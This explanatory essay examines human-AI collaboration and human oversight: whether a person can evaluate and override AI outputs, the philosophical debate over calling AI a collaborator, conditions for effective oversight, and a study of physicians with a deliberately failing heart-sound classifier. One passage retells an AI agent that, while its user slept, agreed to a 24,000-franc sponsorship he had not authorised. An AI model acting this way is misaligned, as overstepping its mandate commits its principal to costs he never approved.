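# Human-AI collaboration when the human cannot evaluate or override the AI

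## Collaboration, delegation and oversight

Human-AI collaboration is work in which a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system both contribute to a result. Examples include a doctor who reads scans alongside a detection program, a programmer who trades drafts with a coding agent, and an official who signs decisions that software has prepared. The phrase spread quickly among researchers. *Enough With “Human-AI Collaboration”* (Sarkar, 2023) reports that more than 2,250 papers on Google Scholar contained the exact words by December 2022.

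Organisations that use AI systems often promise human oversight, meaning supervision by a person with authority to change how the system operates or what effects it has. This promise can be kept only if the person can both evaluate and override the system's outputs. Evaluating an output means telling better than chance whether it is right or suitable. Overriding it means rejecting, changing or stopping it so that the outcome changes. A person can have formal authority over the final decision but lack one or both of these abilities.

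A clerk in a benefits office might receive an application with a recommendation to refuse it. The clerk can approve or reject the recommendation but cannot check it. What does the clerk contribute?

A little arithmetic helps. Suppose the software is right in 90 cases out of 100, and that rejecting a recommendation turns it into its opposite. A clerk who approves everything leaves the score at 90. A clerk who rejects one recommendation in ten, with no idea which are bad, can expect to keep 81 of the good ones and to fix one of the bad ones by luck, for a score of 82. Some real discernment may not be enough either. Write p for the share of recommendations that are right, f for the share of right ones that the clerk rejects and h for the share of wrong ones that the clerk rejects. The office then decides correctly in a share p(1 − f) + (1 − p)h of cases, which beats p only if h/f is greater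 than p/(1 − p). With p at 0.9, the clerk has to be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. With p at 0.99 the figure is ninety-nine. (This treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which in a benefits office they may not be.)

A clerk who cannot check the AI's output does not improve accuracy and may reduce it. The clerk does put a name on the file and give the applicant someone to complain to.

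### Handing a task over

This role could be described as delegation: someone hands a task, with some authority over how to do it, to another party and judges the work by its result, if at all. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by the Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), argues that delegation requires more than splitting a job into parts and assigning them. It defines "intelligent delegation" as a series of decisions about who does what that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and boundaries, a clear statement of intent, and some mechanism for establishing trust between the parties. This is a standard for delegating well, and plenty of actual delegation doesn't meet it.

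*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) retells a case from early 2026 that the *New York Times* reported. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and went to bed. Overnight, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. In Yao's terms, the human controlled the "what" and the agent controlled the "how", but nobody had told the agent that the "how" did not include spending a large sum.

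The clerk, by contrast, never delegated anything. The employer chose the software, decided which files it would process and put a person at the end. Authority has passed from the employer to the system, and the clerk receives the system's output as something close to an instruction. Yao has a separate category for cases where the human follows the AI's lead and acts as its physical executor. It includes the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, who filed a brief citing court opinions that ChatGPT had made up. Those lawyers could have looked the cases up, and ordinary source-checking was enough to expose them, but the clerk has nothing to look up. Tomašev and colleagues also allow for delegation from machine to human. Their present-day example is the software that ride-hailing and logistics firms use to assign tasks to workers and set their performance targets.

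### What acting together requires

Two parties can contribute to the same result without collaborating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* discusses an example from the philosopher John Searle, who imagined people scattered about a park all running to a central shelter when it starts to rain, and then the same people making the same movements as dancers in a performance. They act together only in the performance, which suggests that outward behaviour alone does not determine whether an action is shared.

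AI researchers most often borrow their account of the difference from Michael Bratman's 1992 paper on what he called shared cooperative activity. In his account, each participant intends that they act together and that their subplans mesh. Two people do not share an intention to paint a house, for example, if one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple. All of this must also be common knowledge between them. Bratman identified three features of such activity: commitment to the joint activity, mutual responsiveness, and commitment to mutual support.

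*Designing Human-Agent Collaborations* (Cila, 2022) illustrates responsiveness and support with two flatmates cleaning their living room. They are responsive when John finishes dusting before Bob starts to vacuum, and Bob supports John when he lifts the sofa so that John can reach underneath. Commitment also creates social obligations. *Just How Joint Is Joint Action in Infancy?* (Carpenter, 2009) gives the example of a lunch date: if you spot someone you would rather eat with, you cannot simply leave, at least not without an apology. According to *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (Hoffman, 2003), Bratman settled for requiring a commitment to help in some relevant circumstance, since people often help only in exchange for something.

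Bratman distinguished responsiveness in planning from responsiveness in action. If John agrees to vacuum before work and Bob to mop after it, their plans mesh, but neither adjusts to the other once the work begins. Bratman called this "prepackaged cooperation", which falls short of full cooperation. A clerk and a recommendation system are at best in this position, and even that description is generous, since the clerk had no part in making the plan. Bratman was also describing small groups of equals. He set aside institutions with structures of authority, such as an orchestra following its conductor, and most workplaces that use AI have such a structure.

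Nobody in this literature argues that current AI fully meets Bratman's conditions. Yao states that it does not, because present systems do not form "we" intentions or take part in common knowledge. They do imitate the outward signs of shared activity by adjusting to feedback, breaking goals into steps and keeping track of long exchanges. Yao argues that this creates a "functional illusion" of shared activity, under which users trust the system and reduce their oversight. Yao presents no new measurements of this effect on users and relies on older research into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself.

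### The quarrel over the word

Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson would drop the word "collaboration" altogether. In *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), they argue that calling two parties collaborators assumes that they are, or behave as if they are, capable of comparable forms of intentional action, moral agency or moral responsibility. A surgeon and a student nurse can collaborate despite their unequal rank because both are moral agents. On their account, a machine may have considerable independence in choosing its means, but a human always chooses its ends, and that human's interests may differ from those of the person using it. They add that AI at work is mainly an extension of capital, and that the employer will usually own and operate the "co-worker".

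The political point holds even if one rejects the claim about moral agency. The recommendation system in the benefits office might have been tuned to keep spending down, and a clerk encouraged to see it as a colleague would have less reason to ask who tuned it and for what purpose. Human colleagues also work towards goals set by their employer, but they can think those goals are wrong and say so.

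*Collaborating with Artificial Intelligence* (Chung, 2026) raises a related objection, that collaborators are comparably capable, expressly willing to engage, and in a position to make decisions from the start. Chung applies this to the machine, whose willingness the literature tends to leave out. The objection applies at least as strongly to the human, since the clerk was never in a position to decide anything and may not have been willing to engage.

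Sarkar objects to calling AI a collaborator because the term credits a machine with the work of the people who label its training data. The roots of "collaborate" mean "to labour together", so the term implies that the machine contributes labour of its own. With ordinary software there are two parties to credit, the toolmaker and the tool user, like the blacksmith who makes a chisel and the sculptor who works with it. AI adds the data labellers, many of them poorly paid workers in the Global South. Sarkar cites a *Time* investigation that found Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour for work on the filters that keep toxic text out of ChatGPT. Sarkar prefers the terms "tool" or "instrument".

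This is a persuasive point about credit, but "tool" has its own flaw as a description of the clerk's situation, because it suggests that the user has control. A sculptor sees where the chisel cuts and can lift it. Yao reserves the category of pure tool use for people who, unlike the clerk, keep step-by-step control and decide what to do with each bounded output.

Researchers who still call work with AI "collaboration" mostly accept the philosophical objections but deny that they matter for their purposes. Cila uses Bratman's three marks as a guide for designers and says that working with an agent need not copy every feature of working with a person. Yan (2025), writing about education in *From Passive Tool to Socio-cognitive Teammate*, grants that AI may never be an authentic partner and proposes the term "functional collaborator" instead. Yan divides the possible roles into four levels,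 from lowest to highest: an adaptive instrument that only executes commands, a proactive assistant, a co-learner and a peer collaborator. Yan describes the lowest level as a master-servant relationship, so the functional usage does not automatically cover all software with a chat interface.

In *There is No 'AI' in 'TEAM'! Or is there?*, Richter and Schwabe (2025) define human-AI collaboration more broadly, as a synergistic partnership in which humans and AI work together toward collective outcomes. They hold that complementary contributions can make up for missing mutual understanding. On its own, that definition could include the clerk, since there is a collective outcome and both parties were involved in it. But they also write that people must understand when to trust a recommendation and when to override it based on what they know about the context, and this requirement excludes the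 clerk.

The functional use of "collaboration" is defensible because it requires each party to contribute to a shared result and to be able to change what the other does. A programmer who runs an agent's code, finds a bug, sends the code back and has a mistake of their own pointed out in return is collaborating in this sense, whatever one thinks about the agent's intentions. This definition answers the objection from moral status because it doesn't require the machine to have any. But it demands more of the human, who must be able to correct the machine's work.

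### How often the human gets a say

People seem to want to keep some control over the tasks they delegate to AI. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults with experience of AI about 45 everyday uses, from finding recipes to suggesting diagnoses. In their written answers, respondents often favoured letting an agent carry out much of a task while they kept some involvement, oversight or final authority. The survey recorded preferences, so it does not show whether respondents could have used the authority they wanted to keep, and "final authority" can refer to very different mechanisms.

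*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies that machinery using the oracle machine, a concept from computability theory. An oracle machine is a program that runs by its own rules until it reaches one of certain marked states. At each marked state, it sends a question to an outside source, called the oracle, and continues once it receives an answer. In the paper, the program represents the whole design of the decision process, and the oracle is a human.

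Everything then depends on which questions are *real queries*. A query is real if the computation forks at that point and the branches do not all lead to the same set of possible outputs. If the program ignores the answer, or reaches the same result by another path, the query was not real. The human may also halt the program at any query, and a halt with no output does not count as one of the possible outputs. That leaves three main cases:

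- In *trivial monitoring* there are no real queries. The input alone fixes the output (mathematically, the program computes a total function), and the human can only let it through or stop it.
- In *endpoint action* there is exactly one real query, at the end, and the human's answer is the output. This corresponds to what logicians call a many-one reduction.
- In *involved interaction* there is more than one real query, with potentially no limit fixed in advance, which corresponds to a Turing reduction.

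Their example is a route planner. Under trivial monitoring, it shows the driver one route to accept or reject. Under endpoint action, it shows several routes and the driver picks one. Under involved interaction, the driver helps decide everything from where and when to travel to the number of stops.

In trivial monitoring, a person delegates the task and keeps only the ability to stop the system. Endpoint action is also mostly delegation, because the system does the preparatory work and a person takes the last step, like a manager choosing from a shortlist that an assistant has drawn up. Only involved interaction allows Bratman's responsiveness in action, because the human's answers can change what the system does next, and the system's output can then change what the human asks for.

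The clerk's classification depends on what "reject" does, which the screen does not show. The clerk is a trivial monitor if "reject" merely stops the file, but is performing an endpoint action if it grants the benefit. Chiodo and colleagues admit that the classes are hard to tell apart in practice, since a designer can build a process that collects a person's answers and then ignores or even inverts them.

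The scheme also leaves out human limits, as its inventors point out. Twenty fixed yes-or-no questions about a journey are formally equivalent to one choice at the end among 2^20 (1,048,576) routes, but a driver can answer twenty questions and could not read through a million routes.

More important for the clerk, the classes describe how a human's answer can affect the output, but not whether the answer is any good. Chiodo and colleagues say they do not assume the human is correct. A clerk could guess at forty real queries on every file, and this would count as involved interaction even though it would be worthless. Chiodo and colleagues warn about a version of this, where people mistake the quantity of interaction for its quality. The formal scheme therefore captures the power to override but not the ability to evaluate, which belongs with the conditions on the overseer that they take from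 Sterz and colleagues (understanding, self-control, the power to intervene and fitting intentions).

They nonetheless recommend more involvement where possible, because each real query reveals something of what the system is doing and breaks one large black box into several smaller ones. But more involvement also makes responsibility harder to trace. After a long exchange it may be impossible to say which answer, or which part of the computation, led to the failure, and they call this trade-off unavoidable. Yao is more hopeful and proposes that courts read the log of the interaction to find where it departed from the authorised task. That would probably work in the Davos case, since the log should contain the moment at which the agent agreed to pay. It would work less well where a person and a system had formed a judgment together over fifty small exchanges, because a log records who supplied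 what and when, but not what would have happened if one of the answers had been different.

### Two separate questions

Much of the dispute over the word "collaboration" confuses two questions whose answers can vary independently. The first is whether an AI can be a partner at all, which is a question about minds, intentions and moral standing. The second is whether a particular human can act as a partner, which depends on what that person knows and can see, and on what happens when they say no.

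Even if philosophers agreed that some AI system has genuine intentions and cares about the joint task, the clerk would still have no way to choose between the two buttons. The programmer, who can test and rewrite an agent's code, would lose nothing if the agent had no inner life.

People can also stop functioning as partners when they work with other people, where nobody doubts that both parties are agents. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of an *authority gradient* from aviation. When two people differ greatly in capability, experience and authority, they communicate less well and errors follow. A junior pilot who sees a problem but doesn't dare to mention it is still a colleague and a moral agent, but isn't functioning as a partner while staying silent. We can therefore judge case by case whether the human is functioning as a partner, even if we can't settle whether the machine is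 an agent.

### Reasonable trust without checking

It can still be reasonable to rely on work one cannot check, as patients do when they trust an anaesthetist to get the dose right. Wheeler and colleagues distinguish handing over a whole task from taking advice, and handing it over can be the sensible choice. But the trust needs a basis, which for a human specialist is usually a track record, credentials and recourse if things go wrong.

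The safeguards that delegation needs depend on the task. When someone can easily verify the result, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can check, Tomašev and colleagues speak of "trustless" delegation, and the specialist's reputation hardly matters. When verification is difficult, as in open-ended research, they see a choice between a highly trusted delegate and expensive oversight. They also want stricter limits on actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email rather than drafting one, because a mistake may do much more harm.

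A track record is useful only if someone found out how the earlier cases ended. In an office like the clerk's, an applicant who is wrongly refused may go away, and the refusal then looks correct in the files. Tomašev and colleagues point out that current models are prone to overconfidence even when they have the facts wrong, so confident output is no substitute for a track record. Credentials mean that an outside body examined the specialist and, in many professions, can revoke the licence. Recourse means that someone can reverse the decision, or at least has to answer for it.

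A specialist may also have aims that differ from those of the person who delegated the work, and may withhold information to pursue them. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. Professional duties exist partly to contain it. For example, an anaesthetist owes the patient care no matter who pays the hospital. The concern that Evans, Robbins and Bryson raise about who sets a machine's ends is the same problem.

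The employer in the benefits office may have tested the software on thousands of old files, obtained an independent audit and set up a working appeals process. It would then have good grounds for delegating. But the clerk, who has not seen the test results and does not hear how appeals turn out, would have no better grounds for pressing one button than the other.

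## What a person needs in order to evaluate and override

The clerk in the benefits office has two buttons but no basis for choosing between them. Test results and information about appeals would help, but a person with both could still fail as an overseer, for instance because of exhaustion or because nobody acts on the rejections. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and conclude that an overseer is effective if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

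### Four conditions

*Causal power* is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. How much a person needs depends on the job. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button. For a program that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and report problems to the supplier. Overseers lack causal power if the stop button is broken or the organisation ignores whatever they enter. These options are pseudo-choices because using them cannot change the outcome for the better. A person who can halt a production line has a real option, even when halting it would be foolish.

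*Epistemic access* is enough knowledge of the system and the situation to see a risk and know what would avert it. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, retells a philosophers' example of someone who lacks it. Herbert, an executive with the final say over hiring, rejects an applicant called April on the recommendation of an accredited program. The program is biased against Black women, but it does not show its reasoning, and Herbert has good grounds for thinking it fair. He could overrule it at any time, but he does not know that he should. Sterz and colleagues allow an overseer to be ignorant of a great deal, as long as they know enough to do the job.

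*Self-control* means that a person can choose any of the available actions and carry it through. Severe lack of sleep removes it, and so can a job like supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which may be so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. A fast reflex can still be self-controlled, as when a worker slams the stop button because a robot is about to injure someone.

An overseer with *fitting intentions* wants to reduce the risks while giving other people's interests their due. A racist who oversees an admissions program and deliberately overwrites high rankings for people of colour meets the other three conditions and uses them to do harm. A more ordinary failure is a conflict of roles. For example, a manager may have to correct unfair rankings but also interview only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people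 who look weaker on paper.

A person needs epistemic access to evaluate an output, and causal power and self-control to override it. Sterz and colleagues also require fitting intentions. They leave open how much of each condition is enough, since all four come in degrees and a hospital and a warehouse need different amounts. That is sensible, but an employer cannot determine from the definition alone whether a given clerk meets the conditions. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, overlaps with much of this definition but contains little about intentions.

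### Is an equipped overseer morally responsible?

Sterz and colleagues also claim that an overseer is morally responsible for reducing a risk if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. They sum this up as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". If they are right, an employer cannot fairly blame overseers whom it has not equipped to do the job.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes some hard cases. It builds on the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action when they have "guidance control" over it, meaning that the process that led to the action responds to reasons and is the person's own. Coercive threats, brainwashing and strong nudging can therefore excuse people.

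Suppose a manager threatens to fire the clerk if she rejects another recommendation. She knows that the recommendation in front of her is wrong, the button works, and she is able to press it. Read literally, the three conditions still hold and the threat does not reduce her responsibility, which seems harsh. Sterz and colleagues could reply that she lacks self-control, because they want overseers to be free in a relevant sense and they define self-control by reference to guidance control. But we would then need a theory of responsibility to decide how much pressure from a boss or a screen removes self-control, and the three conditions were supposed to provide that theory.

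A person's role matters too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that responsibility depends partly on someone's place in a recognised system of duties. A technician repairing a printer in a control room might notice a warning, understand it and be within reach of the stop button. Ignoring the warning would be wrong, but the technician never had a duty to watch the screen. Sterz and colleagues write about people who already hold the oversight job, so they can take the role for granted.

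The claim is weaker in the other direction, that anyone who lacks one of the conditions is not responsible. A drunk driver has no self-control at the moment of the crash but is still responsible, because they chose to drink knowing that they would drive. The same is true of an overseer who arrives drunk for a shift. We can rescue the claim about responsibility by applying the conditions to the earlier decision to drink, but then the equation fails, because this overseer is responsible and may sincerely want to prevent harm, yet is too drunk to oversee the system effectively.

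Fischer and Ravizza argue that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result because they knew the coin was random. A clerk who knows that she cannot judge the software's recommendations is in a similar position, except that her employer chose the software. If her employer also knew that she could not check it, most of the responsibility is the employer's.

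### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to define "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. They apply it to the whole system, including the people and institutions around the machine, and propose two necessary conditions for it.

The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the relevant facts. A program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs failed this condition. It did well only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Tracking depends on what the system would have done had the facts been different, which a good record on familiar cases does not show.

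Meaningful human control depends mainly on how far a machine's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons, which is called tracking. The controllers may be designers or legislators who are far from the machine. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022) contrasts this notion with engineering theories of control that concentrate on the causal link between a controller and a machine. For example, a city could improve tracking by giving automated cars their own lanes, so that they never meet a cyclist, even though this gives nobody more causal power over a car.

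The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand what it can do, and that the same person can understand that others may rightly hold them to account for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will decide when to use it, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Although everyone means well, this leaves a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody meets the usual conditions of blame.

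A benefits office could pass this test without any help from the clerk if a manager understood the software and accepted responsibility for it, but the clerk would still fail the test of Sterz and colleagues. The accounts also differ on bad intentions. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may have meaningful human control over it and is plainly culpable, but nobody would call that commander an effective overseer.

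### What the overseer needs in practice

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, turn the conditions into a practical framework. Monitoring works only if the right information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervention works only if the overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to act, and some feasible action addresses the risk.

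The information a person gets should include evidence that is independent of the AI's own account. The AI's explanation also needs checking, and it may be persuasive even when the answer is wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The proportion was similar with neutral explanations and lower with explanations designed to persuade, although this was an exploratory analysis.

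Material that people can read for themselves seems to work better, but even useful help did little to expose the model's mistakes. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of help for people checking facts, on items where the model was unsure. Giving them search results and evidence without the model's verdict raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the model was right, and did not lower it where the model was wrong. Other formats helped more where the model was right but did more harm where it was wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people the model's two leading answers, again on items where it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the items the model had got right, but the 5.3-point gain on those it had got wrong was not statistically significant.

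Another way to protect a person's judgment is cognitive forcing, which makes people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Sterz and colleagues suggest it because a number on the screen anchors judgment, so a judge who sees a high risk score starts to notice whatever fits it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) dropped the advice altogether. A person and an AI judged each case separately, and a second person broke the tie when they disagreed. Across ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people AI advice. But most of the benefit came from cases where the AI was right, because advised people tended to stick to their own wrong answers, while independent tiebreakers often sided with the AI.

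Skill in the task helps people notice mistakes, and Sterz and colleagues also recommend training that shows people the system's errors before they have to catch them at work. Gaube and colleagues point out that people who rely on an AI get less practice, and so may lose the expertise they need to oversee it. Feedback on past cases helps overseers interpret what they see, but the clerk never hears how appeals turn out.

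A person also needs enough time. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades, or on places where they expected the AI to award points it shouldn't have. An overseer can focus this way only after learning where the system tends to go wrong. Among other things, the participants asked for a clearer account of their role and more insight into how the AI reached its grades.

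Formal authority to override an AI is not enough if working conditions discourage people from using it. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting outputs quickly. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an overseer who has to file a report after every override and cannot fully explain a well-founded suspicion. This person may let a bad output through even with full formal authority and no explicit threat. When Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on a hiring process, they also found that two designated overseers might each leave a decision to the other.

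Finally, the overseer needs a better option than accepting the AI's output. A radiologist who distrusts a program's reading can read the scan, but the clerk has no second way to assess an applicant. Some risks also can't be detected from a single case. Herbert could not have found the hiring program's bias from April's file, but someone comparing thousands of decisions by race and sex might find it quickly. Gaube and colleagues therefore add layers of oversight above the person who handles single cases, including developers who watch aggregate results and can retrain or redesign the system.

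### Why override needs evaluation

The benefits office arithmetic applies to any task with two options, where rejecting one answer means choosing the other. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy (*p* in the clerk's example), and let *f* and *h* again be the shares of its right and wrong outputs that the human overrides. Overrides raise accuracy exactly when *h*/*f* exceeds *a*/(1 − *a*), which means that more than half of them are correct.

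People who cannot tell right from wrong override both at the same rate, *r*. The accuracy of the pair, a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r, then simplifies to

a − r(2a − 1).

This score is below *a* whenever the AI is right more than half the time and the human overrides anything, which is why the clerk's blind rejections lowered the score. Evaluation without override doesn't help either, because if nobody acts on the rejections, the score stays at *a* however good the overseer's judgment is.

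Suppose a skilled reviewer catches 60% of the wrong outputs and mistakenly overrides 10% of the right ones. If the AI gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, the reviewer corrects 60 of its 100 errors but changes 90 correct answers to wrong ones, for a total of 870. The reviewer is six times as likely to reject a wrong output as a right one, but at this level of accuracy, *h* has to be more than nine times *f* for review to help. If the reviewer could halve the false alarms to 5%, the total would be 915. If the AI instead got only 800 cases right, the original reviewer would correct 120 errors and introduce 80, for a total of 840. Whether the same reviewer improves the results thus depends on the system's accuracy, so measured override rates, such as those of the physicians in the next section, mean little without it.

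Overriding the AI successfully is harder when there are more than two options, because rejecting a wrong diagnosis doesn't identify the right one. If the reviewer finds the correct replacement only half the time, rejecting 60 wrong diagnoses yields 30 corrections.

### What accuracy leaves out

The formula counts all errors equally. But 60 repairs outweigh 90 spoiled answers if each error the reviewer repairs would have done more than one and a half times as much harm as each answer the reviewer spoils. Stop buttons rely on this kind of asymmetry, because a needless halt may lose a few minutes of production, while a missed one may result in somebody losing a hand.

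It also treats *f* and *h* as given, although they depend on whether the human knows anything that the AI doesn't. If an applicant's file omits a disability, the software and a clerk reading the same file will probably make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that the decision is right. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. When one of them flags a patient, the probability of disease is 6.5%. When both do, on independent evidence, it rises to 83.1%. If they used the same evidence and always erred together, it would stay at 6.5%.

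Their model represents the world as a pool of small clues, of which the human sees some and the AI sees some. The *overlap*, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. People in the model make one mistake: they treat the AI's recommendation as independent of their own information and so count the shared clues twice. Write τ₀ for the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, and τ_H and τ_A for the precision of the human's and the AI's information. (Precision is the inverse of variance, so higher is better.) The expected squared error is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H) for the human alone. For the human with AI advice, it is

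1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

Suppose τ₀ and τ_H are both 1 and τ_A is 0.5. The human's error alone is 0.5. With advice, it falls to 0.4 if there is no overlap, but rises to about 0.51 if the human already has two thirds of the AI's clues. In this model, advice always helps when the overlap λ is below one half. Above one half, advice makes the human worse unless τ_A exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1). When overlap is very high (above three quarters with these numbers), the advised human is never the best choice, and the decision should go to whichever of the two is better alone. Even at lower overlap, a sufficiently accurate AI does better without the human.

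The damage comes entirely from the double counting, so a person who allowed correctly for the overlap would never lose by seeing the advice. Allowing for it correctly is hard, because the person must know what the AI's recommendation already takes into account. The model is purely theoretical so far, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real workplaces to future work.

People may want human control for reasons other than accuracy. Sterz and colleagues mention autonomy and accountability, and some opponents of autonomous weapons hold that a machine should never decide whether a person lives or dies, however accurate it is. Kozlovski adds that some choices have no right answer. In an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, someone must choose between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither is better, but they are not exactly equal, since a slightly higher salary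 in law would not settle the matter. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that in such cases people can give themselves a reason for one option by committing to it. An employer choosing between two very different applicants may be in the same position, and it could matter a good deal that a person makes that choice.

The person has to know that there is a choice to make and what the reasons are for each option. Herbert saw only a recommendation to reject April, so he could not explain the reasons to her, and he signed a decision he did not understand.

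## Physicians working with a failing heart-sound classifier

A physician who doubts a program's reading of a heart sound can listen to the recording again. The benefits clerk and Herbert had no comparable way to check, so physicians should be more likely to catch a machine's mistakes. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a classifier that got worse as the experiment went on.

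The study included 48 German-speaking participants, recruited between October 2023 and May 2024. The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 of them (37.5%) were final-year medical students. Another 19 were residents, who practise under supervision, and 11 were experienced doctors.

Each participant put on headphones and classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. Half the recordings in each block were abnormal. The screen showed the patient's age group and sex, the spot on the chest where the sound came from, and two visual displays of the sound. Participants could replay a recording as often as they liked.

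The instructions gave the AI's validation accuracy as 96%, but the researchers had edited its recommendations by hand so that 90% were right in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that the system had broken down. No step in the procedure gave participants the right answers.

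Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half had to classify the recording themselves and state their confidence before the recommendation appeared, and could then change their answer. The researchers expected this procedure, called cognitive forcing, to help people catch errors.

### What happened as the AI got worse

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last.

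In the first block, participants averaged 81% accuracy, while the AI alone would have scored 90%. The AI was wrong about one of the ten recordings, so the average participant must have rejected between 0.9 and 1.9 of its nine correct recommendations, depending on how many participants caught the error.

From the second block on, they did better than the AI but worse than people did unaided. Unaided performance was measured from the first answers of the group that judged before seeing the recommendation. Those answers did not get significantly less accurate over the four blocks. On balance, people who worked with the unreliable AI would have done better without it.

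The last block is the easiest to interpret because every recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so every wrong final answer matched the AI's. Participants gave wrong answers in 200 of 480 cases, about 42%. Some of these were probably their own mistakes, since a person who fails to hear a murmur will agree with a wrong "normal" without deferring to the AI. Anyone who had realized that the AI was always wrong could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite answer.

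Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed a decline.

Judging before seeing the AI's recommendation did not help. In the last block, the group that had to answer first scored 52%, close to chance, while the group that saw the recommendation first scored 65%. The effect of the order differed significantly across the blocks, but going by the reported means and spreads, a gap as large as the one in the last block would occur about one time in eleven even if the order made no difference. The result is good evidence against a large benefit from cognitive forcing in this task, but only weak evidence that it does harm.

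The design has other limits. Everyone went through the blocks in the same order, so the effects of the AI's decline could be mixed up with those of fatigue or practice. Unaided accuracy stayed steady, which counts against fatigue and suggests that the mismatched pictures did not make the last recordings much harder to classify. But Schlicker and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the mismatch from that of the wrong recommendations. The AI's accuracy fell from 90% to zero within 40 recordings, whereas a real malfunction might be subtler or come and go. The participants were given no vital signs or medical history and had no patient to examine. A real clinic would offer more information, but also more interruptions and less time. Experience made no difference to the results, but the study had only 11 experienced doctors and could have missed a moderate effect.

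### Automation bias

People probably accepted wrong answers partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, which researchers first described in aviation. Anchoring may also have contributed, since someone who has just read "abnormal" may mistake a faint noise for a murmur.

Medical experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system a good reputation, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, while very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

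People also defer to other people, so some of this deference may not be specific to AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists were second readers of mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had read first. They were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong reading when it came from the AI. A second reader's job is to question the first, which may be why these radiologists deferred less than those in the Dratsch experiment.

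As a further explanation, Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that when people in the group that judged first disagreed with the AI, they may have started to doubt themselves before they doubted the system, even though their own accuracy remained steady. Their confidence in their initial answers had dropped significantly by the third block, while their trust in the AI did not drop significantly until the fourth. The difference in timing is slight, and the study did not test directly whether one drop led to the other.

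The explanation is plausible, though, because the 96% figure gave people a good reason to doubt themselves. Suppose a physician gets 80% of recordings right on her own, believes the figure, and makes her mistakes independently of the AI's. She would expect the AI to be right and herself to be wrong on 19.2% of recordings, and the reverse on 3.2%. When they disagreed, the odds would be six to one in the AI's favour, so she should defer to it.

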